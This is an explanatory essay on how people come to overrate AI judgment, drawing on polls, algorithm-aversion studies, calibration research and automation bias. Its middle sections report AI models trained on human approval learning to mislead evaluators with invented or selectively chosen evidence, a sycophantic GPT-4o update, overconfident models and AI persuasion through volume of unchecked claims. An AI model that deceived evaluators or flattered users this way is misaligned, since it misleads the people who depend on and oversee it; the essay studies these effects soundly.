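# How societies could come to wrongly believe an AI system surpasses human judgment

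## What would it mean for AI to surpass human judgment, and do people believe it does?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work which until recently only people could do, such as drafting letters, reading X-rays or advising on loans. As these systems improve, more people may come to believe that they also judge better than humans. That belief is true in some settings, but where it is false, a society that holds it may hand decisions about credit or medical care to a system that decides worse than people do. Explaining how a public, a profession or a government could come to hold the belief wrongly first requires knowing what it means and whether many people hold it.

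Judgment means deciding what is true, or what to do, when no rule can settle the question from the evidence. A loan officer applies a rule when rejecting an applicant who is under the legal age, but uses judgment when deciding whether a baker who has had two bad years will repay a loan. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. About 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated person holds with 80% confidence turn out to be right. People can also be badly calibrated about a machine, as when a patient feels 95% sure of a chatbot's answers but 70% of them are right.

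Overestimating a system means believing it is more accurate, or more widely capable, than it is. Someone can do this without ranking the system above people. Suppose a hiring program picks the better of two candidates 55% of the time, and the firm's recruiters do so 50% of the time. A manager who thinks the program is right 70% of the time overestimates it, but is still correct that it beats the recruiters. Underestimation is the opposite error and also does harm, since a recruiter who ignores the program will hire worse people.

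### Five things the claim has to name

The claim that AI surpasses human judgment is true or false only once someone specifies the task, the measure of success, the people compared, the resources each side may use and the conditions of use. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes an experiment that shows how much the answer depends on each of these. Participants acted as admissions officers for a master's degree in business. From eight facts about each student's application, they forecast where that student later ranked among classmates on an index of grades, classmates' respect and career success. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts more accurately.

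The size of the model's lead over people depends on the measure. The model's forecasts correlated with the real outcomes at 0.53 and the participants' at 0.16 (1 would be a perfect match, 0 no relation), which looks like a large lead. In one of the studies, the model missed by 22 percentile points on average and the people by 27, which looks like a modest one. Neither was much use at landing within five points of the truth, which the model did in fewer than 20% of its forecasts and the people in about 15%.

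The participants were visitors to a university laboratory, in their early twenties on average, and none was an admissions officer. The researchers had fitted the model to the records of hundreds of past students, while the participants got at most fifteen practice rounds. The conditions were also undemanding, since every case was a student the school had already admitted and nobody had written an application with the formula in mind. The experiment therefore supports the claim that, given the same eight facts, a model fitted to a school's past students ranks its students more accurately, on average, than untrained young adults do. It did not test the broader claim that algorithms beat humans at admissions.

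### Four ways to be wrong

Sometimes AI gives no advantage at all. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared one group's predictions of how long small tasks would take, with and without an AI chatbot, with the times of another group who did them. The tasks were as simple as adding two numbers or naming five Olympic medalists. People expected to need 99 seconds alone and 43.3 with AI, a saving of 55.7 seconds. The actual times were 93.7 and 86.2, a saving of 7.5 seconds, which is too small to distinguish from chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, using AI took ten seconds longer. These beliefs were about speed, not judgment, but the error is similar, because people predicted unaided times fairly accurately and overestimated how much AI would help.

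An AI system's advantage over humans may also be real but limited to the tested task. A chess engine beats every human player, but if the rules changed how one piece moves, a good player could adapt after a sentence of explanation, while programmers would have to modify an engine built for the standard rules.

An advantage may also hold only over people who are unaided or inexpert. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked participants to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them an estimate that some believed an algorithm had computed. The estimate was 163 pounds, and the true weight was 164. An algorithm that accurate would beat most individuals, but this one had only averaged the guesses of 415 other people, so it had no advantage over a crowd.

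Finally, a low error rate can hide severe errors. Suppose a triage system in an emergency department misjudges 30 patients in every thousand and the nurses misjudge 50. If five of the system's errors send home a patient who is having a heart attack, and only one of the nurses' errors does, most people would prefer the nurses. But they couldn't learn about this difference from a report that gives only the overall error rates.

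If people believe an AI system has an advantage over human judgment when it has none, a fair repeat of the test will show that they are wrong. Repeating the test won't correct the other mistakes, because in those cases the original result was sound but people drew the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who doubts the broad claim then seems to be denying the result.

### Where the belief is true

The idea that a mechanical procedure could judge better than an expert is much older than today's AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of making a forecast from the same facts about a person. An expert can weigh the facts mentally, which is the clinical method, or a formula can add them up with fixed weights, which is the statistical method. Dietvorst and colleagues recount that Meehl reviewed 20 studies, on matters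 from academic performance to parole violations, and found that the formulas predicted better than the experts. Many clinicians disliked this finding. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's contribution, describes how he had to argue, against many objections, that the conflict between the two methods was a real problem and not his own invention.

Later evidence mostly supported Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of predictions about human health and behavior and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average. In a preface to a later edition of his book, reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of 136 studies favored the clinician. But mechanical prediction won by a substantial margin in fewer than half of the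 studies that Grove and colleagues pooled (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis).

Formulas probably did better partly because they give the same fact the same weight every time, which a tired clinician does not. The comparison was also only about how to combine information. Someone still had to conduct and rate an interview before a formula could use the rating, and in the business-school experiment the quality of each student's interview was one of the eight facts. Meehl's findings therefore don't imply that a hospital can do without its interviewers.

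Still, this is about as good as evidence for the belief gets. The task was plain, the experts were often working professionals, and the result held across many settings. But average accuracy doesn't show whether the formulas' mistakes, though rarer, were worse.

AI systems have since outperformed people at tasks that no simple formula could do. In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard a certain logic problem is for any computer, which experts had tried for years to settle. Software had checked the proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). It is arguable whether this counts as judgment. Checking a proof only requires following rules, but the system also had to choose which of countless approaches to pursue, and it did this better than the specialists had. Forecasting shows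 more clearly that AI sometimes surpasses human judgment. During the 2026 season, a Google DeepMind model predicted the paths of hurricanes better than the official US forecasts did, as Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, reported that September.

### What people say

In July 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 1,110 American adults something close to the general question, whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. Of those polled, 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. The poll's margin of error is about four points, so neither side has a clear lead.

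The answers moved a long way when YouGov changed the person or the kind of question.

| AI compared with people | AI better | AI worse |
|---|---|---|
| The average person | 33% | 29% |
| The average college professor | 30% | 29% |
| Neil deGrasse Tyson (astrophysicist) | 23% | 27% |
| Barack Obama | 37% | 27% |
| Joe Biden | 51% | 17% |
| Donald Trump | 52% | 19% |
| On questions of factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
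| On questions that need complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| On questions that need creativity | 25% | 37% |

Some of these answers are reasonable, such as rating AI higher on facts than on creativity, or further ahead of a toddler (a net lead of 45 points) than of a high school student (27). Other answers reflect opinions of the people AI is being compared with. Respondents put AI ahead of the average person by 4 points, but ahead of Democrats by 13 and Republicans by 15, even though the average American cannot be that much smarter than both groups. YouGov attributes this to members of each party marking down the other. Much of the figures for Trump and Biden must likewise reflect opinions of the two men.

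The general question also specifies only one of the five things a definite claim needs, the people compared, so nobody could prove either the 33% or the 29% wrong. Someone who answers "better" might be thinking of trivia and someone who answers "worse" might be thinking of raising children, yet the two might agree about every particular system.

Beliefs about particular tasks are easier to test against evidence, and Americans rate AI less favorably on these. Since 2023, the polling firm Gallup and Bentley University have asked whether AI does various jobs better than people, worse, or about as well. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Americans still rated AI worse than people on every task that both the 2023 and 2026 surveys included. But the share who said "worse" fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, and most of those people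 moved to "about as well" rather than "better". Views on hiring recommendations barely changed. Help with homework was the only task for which the share saying "better" rose, from 26% to 29%.

Similar numbers can also support the opposite conclusion. Gallup headed one section of its account of the 2023 results with the finding that majorities thought AI did certain tasks as well as humans or better. Bentley-Gallup (2023) puts those majorities at 68% for customizing what people see online, 65% for recommending products and 60% for helping students with coursework. If 60% said "as well or better" about coursework, and 26% said "better", then about a third said "as well" and about 40% said "worse". Counting the middle group with those who said "better" puts AI ahead by 60 to 40, while leaving that group out puts humans ahead by 40 to 26. Both summaries are accurate, but a reader who sees only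 one will get a wrong idea of what the public believes.

Whether a poll offers a middle answer matters as much as how the pollster reports that answer. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys of attitudes to AI. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer, while 9% said it does more good. Quinnipiac University's poll also asked about harm and good, and 34% said more good and 55% said more harm. The two questions were not identical, but a change in public opinion over a few months is unlikely to explain a 25-point gap in the favorable answer.

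How pollsters recruit respondents can also distort the results. All five of Roser's surveys used probability samples, in which pollsters select people at random. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which anyone can join, and then weights the answers to match the population. Roser cites an opt-in panel in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a probability panel, the figure was 3%. The AI poll may not be that far off, but small differences in it deserve little weight.

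People who dislike AI may also think it is capable. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Few people would fear this if they expected AI to remain unintelligent.

Frequent users of AI think better of it than other people do. In the YouGov poll, they were more likely than rare users and non-users to rate it above humans on all three kinds of question. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, found in its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) that 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in the information it gives, compared with 20% of those who had never used it. Only 5% of all adults had "a lot" of trust. NORC interprets the gap between users and non-users as familiarity building confidence, but it could as easily be that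 people who already trust AI are more likely to use it. A single survey can't show which explanation is right.

The best available evidence suggests that daily users of AI are more confident that they understand it than adults in general, but know little more about it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026 and asked them to mark twelve statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate. Among daily users, 82% said that they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Yet daily users scored 49% on average and all adults scored 48%, roughly what they would get by guessing. The sample was not random, and knowing how AI works is different from knowing when to believe it, so daily users might still be excellent at judging which answers to trust.

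### Aversion and appreciation

One can reasonably argue that the public's main mistake is underestimating AI. In 2023 about two-thirds of Americans said that AI performed worse than humans at recommending whom to hire and at giving medical advice. Both tasks are similar to the predictions on which formulas had been matching or beating professionals for half a century. Many of the doubters have little evidence for their view. In NORC's survey 38% of adults had never used AI in their personal lives, so their opinion of it must come from hearsay, some of it years out of date in a fast-changing field.

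The business-school experiment tested for this kind of error. After the practice rounds, participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay. Some had seen how the model's practice forecasts turned out, while others had seen only their own results, both sets, or neither. The model was the better choice for everyone, yet participants who had seen its results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

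Their explanation is that people forgive a human mistake more readily than a machine's. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among people who had watched it forecast. People's confidence in their own forecasts hardly fell after they saw their errors, although these were larger than the model's. The researchers repeated the exercise with a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model made about half as much error as the participants, but even that did not persuade people to trust it. In the smaller of the two airline studies, the effect among people who had seen the model outperform human forecasts could have been chance, but it was clear in the larger one.

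Other work also suggests that people are reluctant to rely on algorithms. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use forecasting algorithms, although the firms that did made fewer errors. The paper itself found that people will accept an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output, even slightly. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants rejected accusations from an AI system that they should have accepted. Performance still had some effect on their opinions, as participants in the low-accuracy condition thought somewhat less of AI, compared with the average human and with themselves, than those in the high-accuracy condition did.

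Then there is evidence that seems to say the opposite. In the weight-guessing experiment, Logg and colleagues gave all 202 participants the same advice, 163 pounds. Half of them read that it was the average guess of earlier participants, and half that an algorithm had computed it from those guesses. The researchers then calculated each person's weight on advice, which is how far the person moved towards the advice as a share of the distance available:

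weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Logg and colleagues found that people relied more on identical advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person, an effect they named algorithm appreciation. On average, people moved their estimates 45% of the way toward the advice when it had the algorithm label and 30% when it had the human label. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second. The effect also appeared in forecasts of pop-chart positions and of romantic attraction, where one might have expected people to prefer a human. When Logg and colleagues asked researchers in the field to predict the result, they predicted aversion to algorithms.

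The two findings are more compatible than their names suggest. Dietvorst's participants chose between the machine and a human forecaster, usually themselves, and the aversion appeared once they had seen the machine err. Logg's participants weighed a machine against other people as a source of advice, without seeing a track record. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst's own control groups, where nobody had seen any forecasts, people chose the algorithm more often than the human. So people seem to start with a good opinion of the machine and lower it too far when they see it make mistakes. But in experiments from the 1990s that Logg and colleagues review, people preferred an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system", even after seeing the system err.

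If this reading is right, a false belief could last among people who don't find out whether AI advice was correct, because nothing would weaken their favorable first impression. Both teams were able to tell participants the correct answer, but much AI advice goes to people who will never learn it.

In the weight experiment, people who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45. They trusted the algorithm more than they trusted other people, but they still put more than half the weight on their own guess, even though the advice was nearly perfect and their guess was worse. Experienced national security forecasters gave algorithmic advice even less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. A person can therefore rank machines above other people in general and still underuse a particular machine, mostly because people trust their own judgment most.

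### Saying one thing and doing another

What people say about AI is a poor guide to how much they rely on it. Yu and colleagues asked one group whether they would rather do each of a set of small tasks alone or with AI, and people chose AI for 33% of the tasks. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it for 47%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. For five tasks, including adding 27 and 56, an average of 2.3% of people expected to want help, but between 21% and 54% of the people who did them used it. The predictions and the behavior came from different people, so the experiment cannot show that any individual misjudged their own habits, but the gap between the groups is large.

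Using the chatbot also led people to use it more. In a further experiment, researchers told some people to do two tasks with AI, while others did them alone. The first group then chose AI for 44.5% of the remaining tasks, compared with 27.7% for the second. The people with more practice using AI were also more wrong about how much time it saved.

National surveys show the same split. The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC* found in December 2025 that 52% of American adults had used AI for work or study and 34% had high or very high confidence in it. In the Rutgers survey, 27% of respondents used AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it decide alone who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Roughly half said it should have no part in such decisions.

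People can use AI while distrusting it without being hypocrites. "Using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things," said Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the Rutgers report. Nearly a third of employed adults in that survey said that their job required AI. Others are in a hurry, are asking about something that doesn't matter much, or have no better adviser available. A poll question also makes people think of AI in general, with all its bad press, whereas someone using it at a desk is judging one paragraph that looks about right. Some of this reliance already replaces another person's work. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), 20% of employed adults said that AI now handled at least one task they used to give to a coworker or contractor.

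Opinion polls could therefore miss the belief altogether. People may tell pollsters that humans judge better than machines and still let machines settle a growing share of their questions. The Rutgers respondents were more willing to let AI assist than decide, with 34% accepting it as an assistant in hiring and 26% in parole. The distinction between assisting and deciding matters only if the person with the final say sometimes overrules the AI when it is wrong. A parole board that adopts every recommendation has given up the decision, whatever its members tell pollsters about AI. Experiments on following bad advice give reason to doubt that people do overrule AI when they should.

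## Why does a fluent answer seem well judged?

People can overrule a machine's bad advice only if something makes them suspect it is bad, and often their only clue is the wording. Fluent text is easy to read and understand, and today's chatbots write fluently about almost everything. A reader who takes good writing as a sign of good judgment will think well of a chatbot's answers whether or not they are right.

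### A program that understood nothing

People credited computers with understanding long before computers could write well. In *ELIZA* (1966), Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described a program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversations. It searched each sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one and rearranged the sentence by a rule attached to that word. Such a rule could turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?", and it would have worked equally well if nonsense had followed "I am".

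Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy as the setting for his program because a therapist can appear to know nothing without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose. The user therefore supplied most of the intelligence in the conversation. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine, but asked him to leave the room after she had typed a few sentences to it.

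One person's wish for privacy is weak evidence that people thought ELIZA wise. The program made hardly any claims that could turn out false, and its limits were easy to find, because its replies soon stopped making sense when users stopped playing the patient. But Weizenbaum saw a danger in how easily it created an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of credible judgment.

### Why good talkers seem competent

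People inferred thought from speech long before computers existed. As Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recount in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Descartes held that using words appropriately in any situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought. Until recently no machine could use words this way, so the inference rarely misled anyone.

Judging people's competence by how well they explain things works fairly well because knowledge is hard to fake. A mechanic who explains which valve has failed, what it does and why the engine now rattles has probably repaired a few engines. Someone who knew nothing about engines would struggle to invent that explanation, and would be embarrassed if another mechanic heard it. People who are unsure also tend to hesitate or admit they don't know.

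The signs are imperfect because people are on average too sure that they are right (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026). But listeners can correct for this when they learn that a speaker was wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues found in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007) that mock jurors at first believed a confident witness more than a hesitant one. When both turned out to have made a mistake, the jurors preferred the witness who had been unsure about the mistaken point.

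Ease of reading affects belief even when it reveals nothing about the speaker. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against the background. Participants judged the easily read statements true more often. A common explanation is that easy reading feels like familiarity, and statements people have seen before are more often true than new ones. The effect was small and concerned facts most participants didn't know, but people also ask chatbots about facts they don't know.

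A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce a clear explanation without the knowledge a person would need to write it. It writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, and it can produce an invented detail as easily as a real one. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had ChatGPT argue both for and against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The case against the claim was as tidily written as the case for it, but it included the argument that Neptune can't have more than 13 moons because it has 14 known moons.

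In the same work, people judged whether claims were true, some unaided and some after reading a single explanation from ChatGPT. When the explanation was wrong, its readers judged 35% of the claims correctly, compared with 49% for people who had no help. When it was right, they judged 87% correctly, compared with 61%. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so its readers did better overall (74% against 59%). Trusting the explanations was therefore sensible on average, but people could not tell when not to trust them.

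### Measuring the gap

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured the gap between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school physics to medicine. The researchers used the probability that the model gave to its chosen letter (A, B, C or D) as its internal confidence. The third model, GPT-4o, gave short answers to trivia questions. The researchers then asked it whether each answer was true and used the probability that it gave to "true".

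The 301 participants never saw these probabilities. They read each question with the model's answer, usually followed by an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers then used two measures to check both the probabilities and the participants' estimates against the correct answers.

Expected calibration error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one sorts answers into groups by confidence, finds the distance in each group and weights it by the group's share of all answers:

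expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers × |average confidence − accuracy|)

Suppose someone reads ten answers from a chatbot, feels 90% sure of five and 60% sure of the other five, and then checks them.

| Reader's confidence | Answers | Number right | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

Each group contains half the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25 points, or 0.25. A perfectly calibrated reader would score 0.

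The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer inspired more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties usually counting as half. The example has 25 possible pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 9 pairs and the two tie in 12, so the AUC is (9 + 6) ÷ 25 = 0.60. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

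A reader can do well on calibration error and badly on AUC. Someone who felt 50% sure of each of the ten answers would have a calibration error of 0, because half were right, but an AUC of 0.5, because they were no more confident in the right answers than in the wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues found large differences between people and models in both calibration error and AUC, which they call the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. The models' internal confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.78 on trivia, while people reading the ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, people's calibration error was about 0.29, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the error came from overconfidence in the model.

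Part of that overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They picked roughly equal numbers at each level of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 answered only 55% correctly and PaLM 2 only 50%. Someone who knew how well these models usually did would therefore have overestimated their accuracy here. But the choice of questions cannot explain the discrimination gap, because AUC depends only on which answers people trusted more than others.

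The participants' mistake was also narrower than believing that AI judges better than people. Untrained workers in earlier research had scored 35% on similar questions, so participants would have been right to think that GPT-3.5 knew more than they did. When they rejected a model's answer and chose their own, their answers were right 33% of the time and the rejected ones 39%.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", about nine words in all. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in bare answers. Yet they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with bare answers (0.57). Readers probably treated the amount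 of detail as a sign of knowledge, as they might with a mechanic. Ease of reading cannot explain the result, since 115 words take more effort to read than nine. The same habit can also lead people to underrate a correct answer because it is brief.

All three models are now old, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment with current ones. Related studies have had mixed results. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), by contrast, found no evidence that an explanation's style much affected how well people's confidence matched the accuracy of their decisions.

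### Training on approval

Companies usually train chatbots partly on people's opinions of their answers. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The company trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This process rewards accuracy if raters can check the facts, but otherwise it rewards whatever makes an answer look accurate. Suppose a rater who knows no tax law compares a short, hesitant answer about inheritance tax that is right with a long, confident one that is wrong. The rater may well choose the wrong one, and the chatbot will then learn to write more like it.

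Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models of the time. After training on human approval, the models were better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. Evaluators with only a few minutes per item accepted wrong answers more often than they had before the training, by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for computer programs. The trained models supported some of their wrong answers with invented or carefully selected evidence.

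Later evidence suggests that training also affects a model's own confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, but expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by 13.1. In the worst case, the small version of Google's Gemma 3, the error rose from 0.06 to 0.38. The models were also more confident in the same answer when the conversation attributed it to them rather than to the user.

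This training mixes imitation of good examples with rewards, so the comparison alone cannot show that approval caused the damage. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often favor confident answers whether or not they are correct. Rewarding only correct answers would not fully solve the problem either. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses none, a system scores best by always guessing rather than answering "I don't know."

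Training a model on users' approval can also reward flattery, which users can mistake for good judgment. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened a check on flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were in the right, rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

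People can prefer advice that helps them less, even when it doesn't flatter them. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) gave advice in eight styles to 98 people who were judging whether claims were true. Participants most liked a style that drew attention to plausible but tangential context, but their accuracy rose most with step-by-step reasoning and with plain statements of the relevant facts. The result is preliminary because the study used only five claims per style, but it suggests that a company can raise its users' satisfaction without improving their decisions.

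### More claims, more persuasion

If people take detail as a sign of knowledge, a system that can produce unlimited detail should be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of them, a participant discussed a British policy question by text with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters, who included four world champions. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic, those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

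Volume seems to explain most of AI's advantage. AI replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

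Listeners almost entirely failed to notice false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders (and fewer hedges), so an assured tone was not the cause.

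Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a machine, so these results must come from the text itself rather than the reputation of AI. The results don't show directly that anyone came to believe AI judges better than people. Most of the effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But it may fade less in people who talk to a chatbot every day, because they don't go months between conversations.

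### The end of "I don't know"

Good judgment includes knowing when to decline to answer a hard question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI changes that decision. In five experiments, 3,132 people tried to answer six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could say "I don't know". Some could also ask an AI system, and in the last experiment its answer appeared automatically.

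In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people with access to it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. People with access also did much worse. When no money was at stake, they answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. Some participants must have abandoned answers they knew, or could have worked out, for a wrong suggestion from the AI.

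Only the third experiment measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Small payments for accuracy narrowed the gap, with averages of 37.7 and 73.5. Some of the gap must come from people who declined to answer and then reported low confidence. But even if all of them had reported zero, the rest of the unaided group without payments would have averaged only about 36.

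Participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". At the average rates of right and wrong answers in that experiment, people with AI lost about 38 cents over the six questions and people without it lost about 8 cents. They would have lost nothing by declining every question. Having money at stake did make people consult the AI less and answer more accurately, so their deference was partly due to a lack of effort.

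Marcoccia and colleagues designed the experiments so that the advice would be wrong. They asked about details that people rarely write about online, and chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, except the hardest. The low accuracy therefore doesn't show how well AI usually performs. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right, in which case answering more questions would often be the better choice.

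The experiments also tested the effect of having an answer available, which is different from the effect of fluency. No group saw a clumsy or hesitant wrong answer, or the same answer from a stranger, so the results cannot separate the effect of good writing from the effect of having something to copy. Long explanations are very unlikely to have caused the effect, because the researchers had told the model to answer briefly. A short, definite answer may be enough to make people feel that they know the answer themselves.

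### Matching the words to the confidence

One remedy is to make a model's wording reflect its confidence, so that it writes "I am not sure" when its internal probability is low and "I am sure" when it is high. Steyvers and colleagues had shown participants all levels of wording regardless of the model's confidence. They estimated the effect of matched wording by keeping only the responses in which wording and confidence happened to agree. Among these, both gaps narrowed for all three models. People overtrusted the answers less and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

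Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they could now see which answers to doubt but had little knowledge of their own to replace them with. The benefit might be larger outside an experiment, where a doubtful reader can look something up or ask someone. It might also be smaller, since the experiment did not show how people would react to a system that admitted doubt day after day. They might learn to rely on its expressions of doubt, or stop noticing them.

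Matching a model's wording to its confidence helps readers only if that confidence is a good guide to whether the model is right. A model that gives 95% to a wrong answer would write "I am sure", and readers would be worse off than with neutral wording. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence, which averaged 88%, but the models were right on 79% of questions. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so matched wording would have led readers to trust their answers too much on hard questions and too little on easy ones.

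In one of the tests, models guessed how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and stated the chance that the guess was correct to within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, they put the chance at 34.2% on average, while the figure from life tables was 9.6%. Models that reason at length before answering did much better over the whole test, with a calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the others.

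Some newer models are well calibrated on some tasks. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two of them gave more accurate probabilities than the human tester, although newer models were not always better than older ones. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for putting the likelihood of an event into words, but no model scored above 0.40 for conveying uncertainty. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the narrow task of working out an author's age from their writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher when it was wrong.

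Good calibration on trivia doesn't show that a model's wording about a patient or a loan conveys the right level of confidence. A hospital that wanted a system to say "I am not sure" at the right moments would have to compare the system's confidence with what later happened to the hospital's own patients.

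## Why do people follow wrong advice from a machine, and does experience teach them to stop?

A hospital that hasn't made this comparison depends on its doctors to notice when the system is wrong. People often fail to notice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking for themselves. This habit does harm only when the machine is wrong and people follow its advice anyway, which is called overreliance.

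Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. An omission error is missing a problem that the machine failed to flag, as when a pilot overlooks falling oil pressure because no alarm sounded. To avoid both, the pilot has to doubt warnings and keep watching the gauges when nothing seems wrong.

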